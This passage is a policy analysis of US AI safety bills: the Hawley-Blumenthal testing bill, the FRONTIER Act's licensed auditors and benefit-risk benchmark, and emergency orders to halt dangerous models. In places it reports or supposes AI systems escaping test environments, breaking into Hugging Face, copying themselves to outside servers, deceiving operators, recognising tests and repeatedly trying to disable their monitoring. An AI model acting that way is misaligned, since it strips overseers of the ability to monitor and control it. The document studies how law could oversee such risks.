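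Commerce could not enforce any testing requirement until it had issued the relevant standard. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2024, Commerce would have had until December 2025 to write a three-year plan for the standards. Each standard would then have needed a comment period and normally another 180 days before it took effect. If Commerce had used the full year, the first standard would probably have taken effect no earlier than the second half of 2026.

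### Voluntary standards

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, would create no mandatory standards. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced it in February 2026 with one other senator from each party. The bill would write CAISI into law and give it the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. CAISI's work would include cataloging existing evaluation methods and testing how well they work, research that the stricter bills also need.

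The Commerce and Energy departments would set up a joint testing program, using the national laboratories where necessary. They would prioritize security risks such as autonomous hacking and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and would make their tests automated and reproducible where feasible. Companies could volunteer their models for testing.

*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Sen. Todd Young's office, presented the bill as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI through partnerships between government, business and universities. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the bill in a statement that Young's office published in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). The group called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop AI benchmarks but said the agency lacked resources.

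The Young-Cantwell bill would give CAISI no enforcement power and would not require companies to disclose anything. If a company volunteered material and marked it confidential, CAISI could share it with other agencies only as anonymous combined data. An official considering an emergency order might therefore be unable to see the evidence CAISI relied on. The departments would judge the joint testing program by how well it encouraged collaboration and the use of AI, but would not have to measure whether its tests had become better at finding dangerous models.

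Models submitted voluntarily may also be unrepresentative, since a developer has less reason to submit one it expects to do badly. But developers do have reasons to take part, because they lack the classified knowledge of weapons that government laboratories have. Several developers already have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI.

### Testing before standards

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It covers developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, starting when they take steps to begin training. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and already do classified work, would test the systems.

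Each developer would have to take part in the program and give the department any material it needed, which could include the system's code, its training data, its weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) and details of how the developer built it. Evaluators could use the weights to remove the model's safeguards, train it further to draw out hidden abilities and examine its internal activity for signs that it recognized a test. They could also check whether the training data contained the test questions.

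A developer that did not comply could not release a covered system, even as free open-source software. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

The bill would require developers to submit models for testing before release, as Biometric Update reported. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) likewise described a duty to submit product information to the department before release. However, the bill would not require a model to pass the tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks found, but even if the report concluded that the model could help shut down a power grid, the developer could still legally release it the next day.

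The government could therefore enforce the Hawley-Blumenthal bill without a reliable safety test. It would only have to prove that a company had refused to take part, withheld material or released a model without complying. A bad report might still deter a company from releasing a model, because anyone the model later harmed could argue that the company had known of the danger. But much of the testing would be classified, which could make the report hard to use in court.

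The bill also does not define participation. If the department needed six months to test a model, the developer could argue that it had complied by handing over everything requested and did not have to wait, while the department could argue that participation lasted until the tests ended, a reading that would give it some power to delay releases. The ban on release would begin as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before the program existed. The bill also names no official or court to impose the fine.

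The department would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident." The definition includes loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary and attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators. Loss of control includes behaving contrary to instructions. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that wrote four paragraphs when asked for three, although a court might limit the definition to serious harm. The definition also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which no laboratory test could measure. These problems matter less while no penalty depends on the definition, but Congress would have to fix them before using it to decide which models a company could release.

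The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. If the tests suggested that AI was likely to surpass humans in most areas and escape their control, the department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage this, including possible nationalization.

The table compares the three bills' timetables, counted from the day each became law.

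| Time after enactment | Thune bill | Young-Cantwell bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Risk assessments before deployment | — | No release without taking part in the program |
| 90 days | — | Deadline to establish CAISI by law | Deadline to open the testing program |
| 180 days | Advisory committee on standards | Consortium of companies, researchers and others | — |
| About 1 year | Three-year certification plan | Voluntary testing program | First plan for permanent oversight |
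| Later | Standards take effect | Review after three years of testing | Yearly updates to the plan |
| 7 years | — | Testing program ends | Program ends unless Congress renews it |

### The choice between standards and testing

The main argument for setting standards first is that companies should know what the law requires before the government punishes them. A badly designed test could also keep a harmless model off the market or give false confidence in a dangerous one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill largely avoids blocking harmless models because it doesn't require models to pass, but an official or customer might still take a favorable report as proof of safety.

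The main argument for testing first is that the government needs experience with real models to write good standards. Suppose the Energy Department wanted to be 95% confident that a test for a dangerous ability missed no more than one in ten of the models that had it. By the rule of three, the test would have to catch about 30 models known to have the ability without missing any. If 20 covered models appeared each year and a quarter of them had the ability, finding 30 would take six years. The department could speed this up by training copies of models to have the ability, but it would need the weights, and the copies might be easier to catch than models that developed the ability on their own. A voluntary program would take longer if some developers stayed out.

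Opponents of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill worry that mandatory testing would lead to much heavier regulation. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, acknowledged that it would not let the department regulate AI directly, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines made it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. The sponsors openly want the tests to lead to permanent oversight. Congress would still have to pass another law to impose a pass mark, and the program would expire after seven years by default.

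The same post pointed out that the bill provides no new money. This is a serious weakness because the Energy Department could collect the models but learn little from them without enough staff and computing power.

Giving the department a copy of the weights would create another target for thieves and foreign spies, and the training data it receives may contain personal information about millions of people. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no security standard for stored weights and no limit on how long the department could keep the data or which other agencies could see it. The department could reduce these risks by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's premises, but the bill does not require it to.

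In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited recent attacks by rogue AI agents and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX."

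The bill might not have prevented such attacks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own testing, and the bill restricts only the release of a system outside the company. The Energy Department could recommend, but not require, ways to contain models during tests. Even so, if the bill had become law on the day its sponsors introduced it, the department's first plan would have been due on September 24, 2026, and Congress would now have results from government tests when considering its next bill.

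### What became of the bills

Thune's bill died when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, 16 days after the Senate Commerce Committee reported it. The Young-Cantwell bill was still in that committee in late August 2026, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the same committee, and the Senate has not passed it. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

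The plan to put CAISI in statute has had the most success. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the June 2026 draft of the act included text from the Young-Cantwell bill. The House Science Committee's CAISI bill has the same aim but would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call reported that at the same June markup, the committee approved bills for a voluntary program to track AI flaws and voluntary resources to help companies document their models.

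Parts of the other two bills have counterparts in this year's proposals. The SAFE AI Act would again have the government write safety standards, and the MONITOR Act goes beyond mandatory testing by requiring a license before release. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed outside auditors, whereas Thune's bill had companies certify themselves. Most of the new bills define the models they cover by computing power rather than use, as Hawley and Blumenthal did.

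Cantwell has moved from voluntary standards toward a combination of the two approaches. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described principles she released in October. Under them, NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers complied. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether models help users make biological or nuclear weapons, while outside firms tested whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from their test environments.

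Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat, and Roll Call noted before the midterms that she could return as its chair if Democrats won the Senate. Thune, now the Senate majority leader, has said he is working on a new AI bill without her involvement. Cantwell's framework has no legislative text yet and does not settle how the government would enforce it. The aide said enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties.

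## The FRONTIER Act and licensed auditors

Cantwell's principles call for independent auditors but leave their powers to later negotiation. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, defines those powers in detail. It would federally license private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge how well the largest AI developers control catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't specify any tests, so each IVO would propose its own methods, and a Commerce Department official would decide whether they were good enough. Developers would have to hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its findings. But the July text sets no fine for a developer whose IVO concludes that a model is too risky.

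### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte shows that the draft already defined IVOs and the benchmark they would apply. The draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

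The two sponsors turned one part of that draft into the July bill, which the Washington Examiner covered in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana joined them on the bill, as did Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Houchin cited a model that had escaped from its developer's testing environment.

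The sponsors also dropped the draft's title on whistleblowers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* noted, and narrowed the preemption of state laws. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had criticized the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, though Purser still wanted improvements.

The July text does not mention CAISI. It gives the rulemaking and licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. It authorizes no money for this work, and its only fees would cover the cost of registering developers.

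### Three tiers of developer

The July text on Trahan's House website sorts developers into tiers by computing power, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
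| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, regular reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI | IVO assessments at least every six months |

A company has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion on training but had not sold anything would stay in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, an audit or an IVO, even if it were using a dangerous model internally. A parent company could not avoid the higher tiers by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending.

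The under secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Safety frameworks and annual audits

A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests its models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have to cover how the developer secures model weights and responds to incidents. The developer would choose the thresholds, but the under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks.

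The bill requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. If a company promised not to release any model that completed a named cyberattack test, and then released one, the government could prove the violation from the company's own records. The government would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to "weigh risks carefully," so the rule gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

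A developer could also avoid violating its framework by weakening it just beforehand. The bill requires the developer to publish a justification for any significant change, but allows it 30 days after the change to do so. The under secretary's minimum requirements could limit such changes, but only if those requirements were specific.

An outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework. This auditor does not need a federal license. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. One provision calls for giving the under secretary a redacted copy, which is inconsistent with another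 that requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

This audit does not depend on a reliable test of model safety, but a company with a weak framework could pass it every year.

### Transparency and incident reports

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report would have to state the model's intended uses and restrictions, the results of any catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, and the extent to which outsiders took part in assessing the model. The bill would bar developers from knowingly giving a false impression, but it would protect statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

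Developers would also have to report "critical safety incidents" to the under secretary. These include the theft of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it has occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

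If an engineer finds logs at 9 a.m. on Monday showing that an AI agent has copied itself to an outside server, the developer would have to report it by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if the copying happened in March. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore go months without having to report anything, and one that never read its logs might never have to. The bill also does not define loss of control, so developers may disagree about whether an agent that briefly left its test environment counts.

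Large developers would also send the under secretary a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule agreed by both sides. These summaries could give officials early warning of a powerful model, since the public transparency report is not due until the model's release.

### How IVOs would get and lose a license

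To become an IVO, an organization would submit a plan to the under secretary describing the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it would use. The plan would also have to identify the IVO's technical staff and subcontractors, and explain how the IVO would keep its methods up to date, prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them.

Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed achieved acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. No existing method can guarantee that result, so the under secretary might not be able to license anyone if they read "ensure" literally, and could license a weak plan if they read it loosely.

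The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if, for example, its plan was misleading, it had lost its independence, new technology had made its methods obsolete, or models it had verified failed to meet the benchmark. An IVO could keep its license after a model failed the benchmark if it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer had not made.

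That exception protects an auditor whose advice a developer ignored. It also gives IVOs a reason to list every weakness they can think of, so that whatever goes wrong later will already be in the report. An official reading 200 warnings of similar weight may not be able to tell which one requires action.

The rule on obsolete methods might require the under secretary to revoke several licenses at once if several IVOs relied on the same technique. This could happen if researchers discovered that new models behave well in a widely used set of tests only because they recognize the tests. The bill does not specify what a developer should do if its IVO loses its license and no other IVO has room for a new client.

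The bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO. Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the under secretary first licensed one able to take on work, so the duty would never begin if the under secretary licensed no one. If the July text became law on March 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first license followed six months later, developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first assessment might not arrive until August 2029.

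### The assessment cycle

Once hired, an IVO would continuously assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models the developer used only internally. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential information, and the IVO would have to disclose any significant limit on its access.

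The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate changes before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send that opinion to the under secretary and publish a redacted version of the report.

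This cycle does not require an assessment before a model is released. A developer could receive a favorable report in January and release a much more capable model in February, and the next regular report might not be due until July. The bill partly makes up for this with supplemental reports. An IVO that decided its earlier favorable finding was no longer valid would have seven days to report the change. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a result or after a significant change to a model.

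### Whether benefits outweigh the risk

An IVO would measure the developer against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

In the simplest case, suppose the benefits are certain and only one kind of catastrophe is possible. The benefits B outweigh the risk if they exceed the loss L multiplied by its probability p. The break-even probability is therefore:

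p = B / L

A hypothetical model has $50 billion in anticipated benefits but might cause a $2 trillion catastrophe. The break-even probability is 50/2,000, or 2.5%. The model meets the benchmark if the true probability of catastrophe is lower than that.

If the best available evidence shows only that the probability is between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss is between $2 billion and $200 billion, and the same evidence supports either verdict. Two competent IVOs could disagree just because they averaged the range differently. One that took the ordinary midpoint, about 5%, would get an expected loss of about $100 billion and fail the model. Another might take the geometric midpoint, 1%, which is ten times the low estimate and a tenth of the high one. It would get $20 billion and pass the model.

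An IVO could read the word "ensure" cautiously, as requiring that the benefits exceed the loss even at the top of the range, in which case this model would fail. The bill leaves this open, but it requires the under secretary to write minimum requirements for assessments. Those could specify how IVOs must treat uncertainty, which would matter more for the invented model than any test result.

The benefits are also hard to measure. The developer will usually know most about them, and it has a reason to overestimate them. The bill does not give a time period or a baseline for measuring them. If a competitor already sold a nearly identical model, the new one might add only $2 billion in benefits, and the break-even probability would fall from 2.5% to 0.1%.

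Even with perfect measurements, the benchmark would permit some alarming risks. A model with $500 billion in benefits could meet it despite a 20% chance of causing the $2 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss would be $400 billion. Federal transportation officials have valued a prevented death at about $13 million, which would put 51 deaths at about $660 million. On that measure, a model with $50 billion in benefits could also pass even if it were certain to cause one incident with 51 deaths. An IVO might refuse to compare deaths with profits, but the bill provides no other method.

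The benchmark might also let a developer skip a cheap safeguard. Suppose the $50 billion model has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, and a $10 million safeguard would cut this to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $20 billion, but the model meets the benchmark without it.

Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in other fields. The Food and Drug Administration does it when it approves medicines, using clinical trials that measure both in patients. A fixed limit on catastrophic risk would remove the need to estimate benefits, but an IVO would still have to estimate the risk. The benchmark can also settle clear cases. If the estimated chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe ranged from 0.001% to 0.1%, the expected loss would be at most $2 billion, and the $50 billion model would pass by any method. If it ranged from 5% to 20%, the expected loss would be at least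 $100 billion, and the model would fail by any method.

### What the government could punish

Under Section 5(p), a very large developer could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, not answering its reports, failing to publish a report or refusing an extra assessment. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could sue to collect the fines and to get a court order requiring compliance.

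| Conduct by a very large developer | Fine under the July text |
|---|---|
| Not hiring an IVO | Up to $1 million a day |
| Withholding records or systems from the IVO | Up to $1 million a day |
| Not answering the IVO's report | Up to $1 million a day |
| Making a false statement in the answer sent to the government | Up to $1 million a day |
| Breaking its own safety framework | Up to $1 million a day, under section 4 |
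| Openly declining a recommended correction | None listed |
| Missing the benefit-risk benchmark | None listed |

No subsection on the list requires a developer to meet the benchmark. The developer must hire someone to assess whether it does, then describe what it has done or will do about any corrections. A company could answer that it disagreed with the IVO and planned to do very little. The IVO would give an unfavorable opinion, but the company would owe no fine as long as it forwarded that opinion to the under secretary on time. If the company promised to fix the problem without intending to, the government could fine it for a false statement.

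The *Section-by-Section Summary* that Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote for the July bill supports this reading. It calls the definition "the benchmark for IVO assessment" and lists no separate duty for developers to meet it.

The government could argue that the bill lets the under secretary require developers to make the corrections that IVOs recommend. The bill directs the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license," and it refers elsewhere to a developer's "corrective action obligations." But the first phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing IVOs, so a developer would argue that it applies only to IVOs. The developer would also point out that section 5(p) sets fines for violating particular subsections and does not mention violations of the rules.

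The under secretary might have more success with the safety framework. The minimum requirements could oblige every large developer to promise in its framework to meet the benchmark. A developer that missed the benchmark would then violate its framework, which section 4 does penalize. But section 4's list of what a framework must contain does not mention the under secretary's requirements. According to Trahan's summary, frameworks must conform to them, but a court would give the bill's text more weight. The government would also still have to prove that the risk outweighed the benefits, and in a case like the invented one, a company could easily find an expert to testify that it did not.

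The list of provisions that carry fines appears to contain a drafting mistake. It includes subsection (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and imposes no duties on developers. It omits the subsections that require developers to keep records for five years and to show the government an unredacted assessment on request. The attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance with those duties.

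If a developer missed the benchmark, customers and investors would see the published part of the bad report. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order. But the July text gives officials no clear way to make a developer reduce a risk that is far too high but not imminent.

### Who would check the auditors

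The private group Fathom welcomed the bill because it would set one public standard without fixing a single testing method in law. Competing IVOs could improve their methods as the science advanced, and the government could revoke the license of any IVO whose work failed in practice. This is a serious advantage over a statute that requires a specific test, because a test of hacking ability that Congress wrote into law in early 2026 would probably have been out of date by December.

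Fathom also argued that the bill would hold both AI companies and IVOs accountable to the standard. It would hold IVOs more accountable, since they could lose their licenses if the models they verified didn't meet the standard. The companies would face bad publicity and possibly an emergency order.

Revocation may also be a weak threat, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless IVO approves five developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is 0.98^25, or about 60%, so the careless IVO would probably have the same clean record as a careful one. To tell them apart sooner, the under secretary would have to repeat the IVOs' assessments, which the bill allows but does not fund.

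Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs careful. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over any catastrophe caused by a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries that result from the IVO's willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model helped cause a blackout that did $5 billion in property damage, the property owners could recover nothing from the IVO that assessed it, however careless the IVO had been.

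The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional act with a wrongful purpose, so gross carelessness is not enough. An IVO that followed the government's rules could not be held liable at all. Victims could not demand the IVO's internal records until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request. They would therefore need evidence of deliberate wrongdoing before they could see the documents most likely to contain it.

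The argument for immunity is that few firms would do the work without it. A single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, and insurers might refuse to cover the risk. But Congress could have limited liability instead, for example by capping it at several times an IVO's fees, which would still have exposed the IVO to financial loss.

IVOs would also depend financially on the companies they judge. The developer would choose its IVO and presumably pay it, and only a handful of companies are large enough to need one. If an IVO had three clients and one left after a harsh report, it might lose a third of its income. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for services other than auditing. The FRONTIER Act bans financial interests and fees that depend on the result for the annual compliance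 auditor. It leaves such rules for IVOs to the under secretary, even though IVOs have the harder job and more reason to please the client.

Letting IVOs choose their methods could make this worse. A developer that expected to fail under one IVO's treatment of uncertainty could hire another with a more lenient method. Both IVOs would be licensed, and each could defend its approach. The under secretary could prevent this by setting a strict minimum for all IVOs, but would then be writing the common testing standard that the bill was meant to avoid.

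The sponsors anticipated some of these problems. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the industry. Those reports could help Congress fix a failing market but would not stop a developer from relying on a weak assessment in the meantime.

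Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's preemption of state laws and its lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. But it does not protect employees from retaliation, and a misleading answer to an IVO is not an incident, so an engineer who knew that the company had hidden a test result from its IVO would have no official channel for reporting it.

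### Attempts to change the bill

The Hugging Face break-in became public around the time the sponsors introduced the bill. In August, Subramanyam, a cosponsor, asked for new language on containing models and for a committee markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The July text deals with containment mostly after it has failed. Developers would have to report losing control of a model, and their frameworks would have to describe how they respond to incidents and cover the security of model weights. But the bill does not require developers to isolate the systems in which they test dangerous abilities.

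A containment rule would be easier to enforce than the benefit-risk benchmark because inspectors would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They could check whether a test environment was connected to the internet, who could override its restrictions and whether anyone was watching the agents. The rule would need exceptions for tests that deliberately give a model internet access.

The committees did not hold the markup. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in early December.

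On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version combines independent verification with a power to block models. Obernolte, the lead sponsor in July, is not sponsoring this version, which may make Republican votes harder to find.

A revised bill could make the benchmark binding by letting the under secretary order a developer to make the corrections its IVO recommended, and fine the developer for disobeying. A court could then enforce a specific instruction, such as restoring a safeguard by a certain date, without having to decide whether the model's benefits outweighed its risks. The developer could still challenge the evidence for the order. Strengthening the emergency power alone would not be enough, because it would not cover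 risks that were excessive but not imminent.

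## Emergency orders to stop a dangerous model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act's July text would let the commerce secretary order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a frontier model, after finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill's auditors would not have this power. The order would take effect when the developer received it, without a judge's approval, and the secretary could issue the first order without testing the model.

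The power covers every frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO. An order could be narrow. It might let hospitals keep using a model while cutting off anonymous accounts, or allow the model to run only with its cyber safeguards on.

### From provisional order to final order

The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. Before issuing it, the secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close, but would have to explain why in writing.

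The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days from that request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever came first. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary would have to issue a final order before then, with a written finding of the facts and the main reasons. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.

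| Date | Step, if the developer receives an order on March 1 |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Provisional order takes effect |
| March 11 | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| April 10 | Last day for a decision, if the developer asked on March 11 |
| April 15 | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses unless the secretary renews it |

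This schedule leaves only five days between the latest hearing decision and the end of the provisional order. If the secretary missed the April 15 deadline, it would be too late for a final order, because the bill allows one only while a provisional order is in force. A second provisional order against the same conduct would need materially different facts. A late decision could therefore allow a dangerous model to go back into use unchanged.

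Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that could remove the imminent risk. The secretary could still issue an order if nobody knew of a fix. A developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

Courts could suspend a provisional order only in a constitutional challenge to the law itself, so a company might lose its main product for 45 days before any judge looked at the evidence. The secretary would have to send the order to congressional committees within three days. The requirement to publish orders would cover only final ones, so customers might learn of a provisional order only when the service stopped working.

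Violating an order could bring a civil fine of up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued. A company with $60 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $164 million a day, so the maximum fine for a single violation would be about 6% of its daily revenue. Executives may worry more about the criminal penalty, which could be up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for anyone who willfully broke an order or directed someone else to break it.

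### Acting without a test

If the secretary had already published "methods bearing on the finding," the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment but could issue a provisional order first. Without published methods, a final order would need only a written statement of the facts and reasons.

This rule keeps the power usable while evaluators still disagree about how to test models, but it gives the secretary a reason not to publish any methods. If a published method called for 50 runs of a cyberattack test and officials had time for only 12, the developer's lawyers would object that the testing was incomplete. The bill is also unclear about whose publications count. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer might argue that CAISI's guide to evaluating uplift, once final, is one of the secretary's published methods.

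At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a contractor suspected of fraud. They define it as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act has occurred. That is a fairly low standard, which courts have compared to probable cause for an arrest. It suits an emergency, but the contracting definition concerns past acts, and the secretary would be making a prediction about a model. The secretary, or a hearing officer the secretary had chosen, would also decide whether the evidence was adequate.

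Tests could supply only part of that evidence. AISI's Zero Energy results would be good evidence that a model can take over a company network. The secretary would also need to show that the model's safeguards were likely to fail and that the resulting attack could do enough harm to be catastrophic under the bill. The best evidence of an impending attack might be an intercepted message between people planning it. But the bill requires the secretary to give the developer "all information" behind the order and makes no exception for classified material, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. Officials might have to choose between revealing an intelligence source to a company and leaving out their strongest evidence.

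### What "imminent" means

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk." Read literally, this covers a present risk of a catastrophe that is years away. The secretary could therefore stop a model now if it could foreseeably help someone release a pathogen in three years. The Supreme Court read similar language this way in Meghrig v. KFC Western (1996), a case about contaminated land. It said a law on "imminent" dangers to health required a threat that exists now, even if people might not feel its effects until later.

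A developer would argue that the harm itself must be close. On the literal reading, almost any catastrophic risk that exists is "present," and "imminent" adds very little. The secretary could even halt a model that had met the bill's own benchmark by having benefits that outweighed its risk. Congress probably did not intend that, so a court might well adopt the developer's narrower reading.

The narrow reading works badly for risks that build slowly or stay constant. Suppose a model has a steady 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. That is about 0.25% over the 45 days of a provisional order, but about 18% over ten years. Because the risk is the same every day, the secretary might never be able to call the catastrophe imminent.

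Another problem is that the bill counts only harm from a single incident, so it could miss harm that accumulates in small amounts. An AI agent that stole $20 million from each of 100 companies over a year would do $2 billion in damage. If a court treated the thefts as 100 separate incidents, none would come close to the $1 billion threshold.

A model that helps design its successors would be hard to stop under either reading. Each new version might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the serious risk might appear several versions later. The secretary would have to show that the current model's development or use presented an imminent risk, and could not rely on what a future model might do.

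Congress could fix part of this by borrowing the emergency test from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which covers dangers that could cause death or serious harm immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove them. The July text gives the government no clear ordinary way to make a developer reduce an excessive risk, so this test would cover many dangers that the narrow reading leaves out.

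### Risks visible only inside a company

Section 8 expressly covers development and internal use, so a company could not avoid an order by keeping a model to itself. The secretary would have more difficulty finding out about the danger, because Section 8 does not let the secretary inspect a developer or demand its records. For the very largest companies, officials could get an IVO's reports and supporting materials, and an IVO would have to refer an imminent risk to the secretary. But a laboratory with little revenue that used its only frontier model internally would not have to tell the government anything until it had a critical safety incident to report.

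Internal evidence may also be ambiguous. Suppose an IVO finds logs showing that an unreleased model tried 40 times to switch off its monitoring and failed every time. The secretary could argue that the model is likely to succeed eventually and escape the company's control. The company could reply that 40 failures show that its controls work. To justify an order, the secretary would also have to explain how an escape could lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

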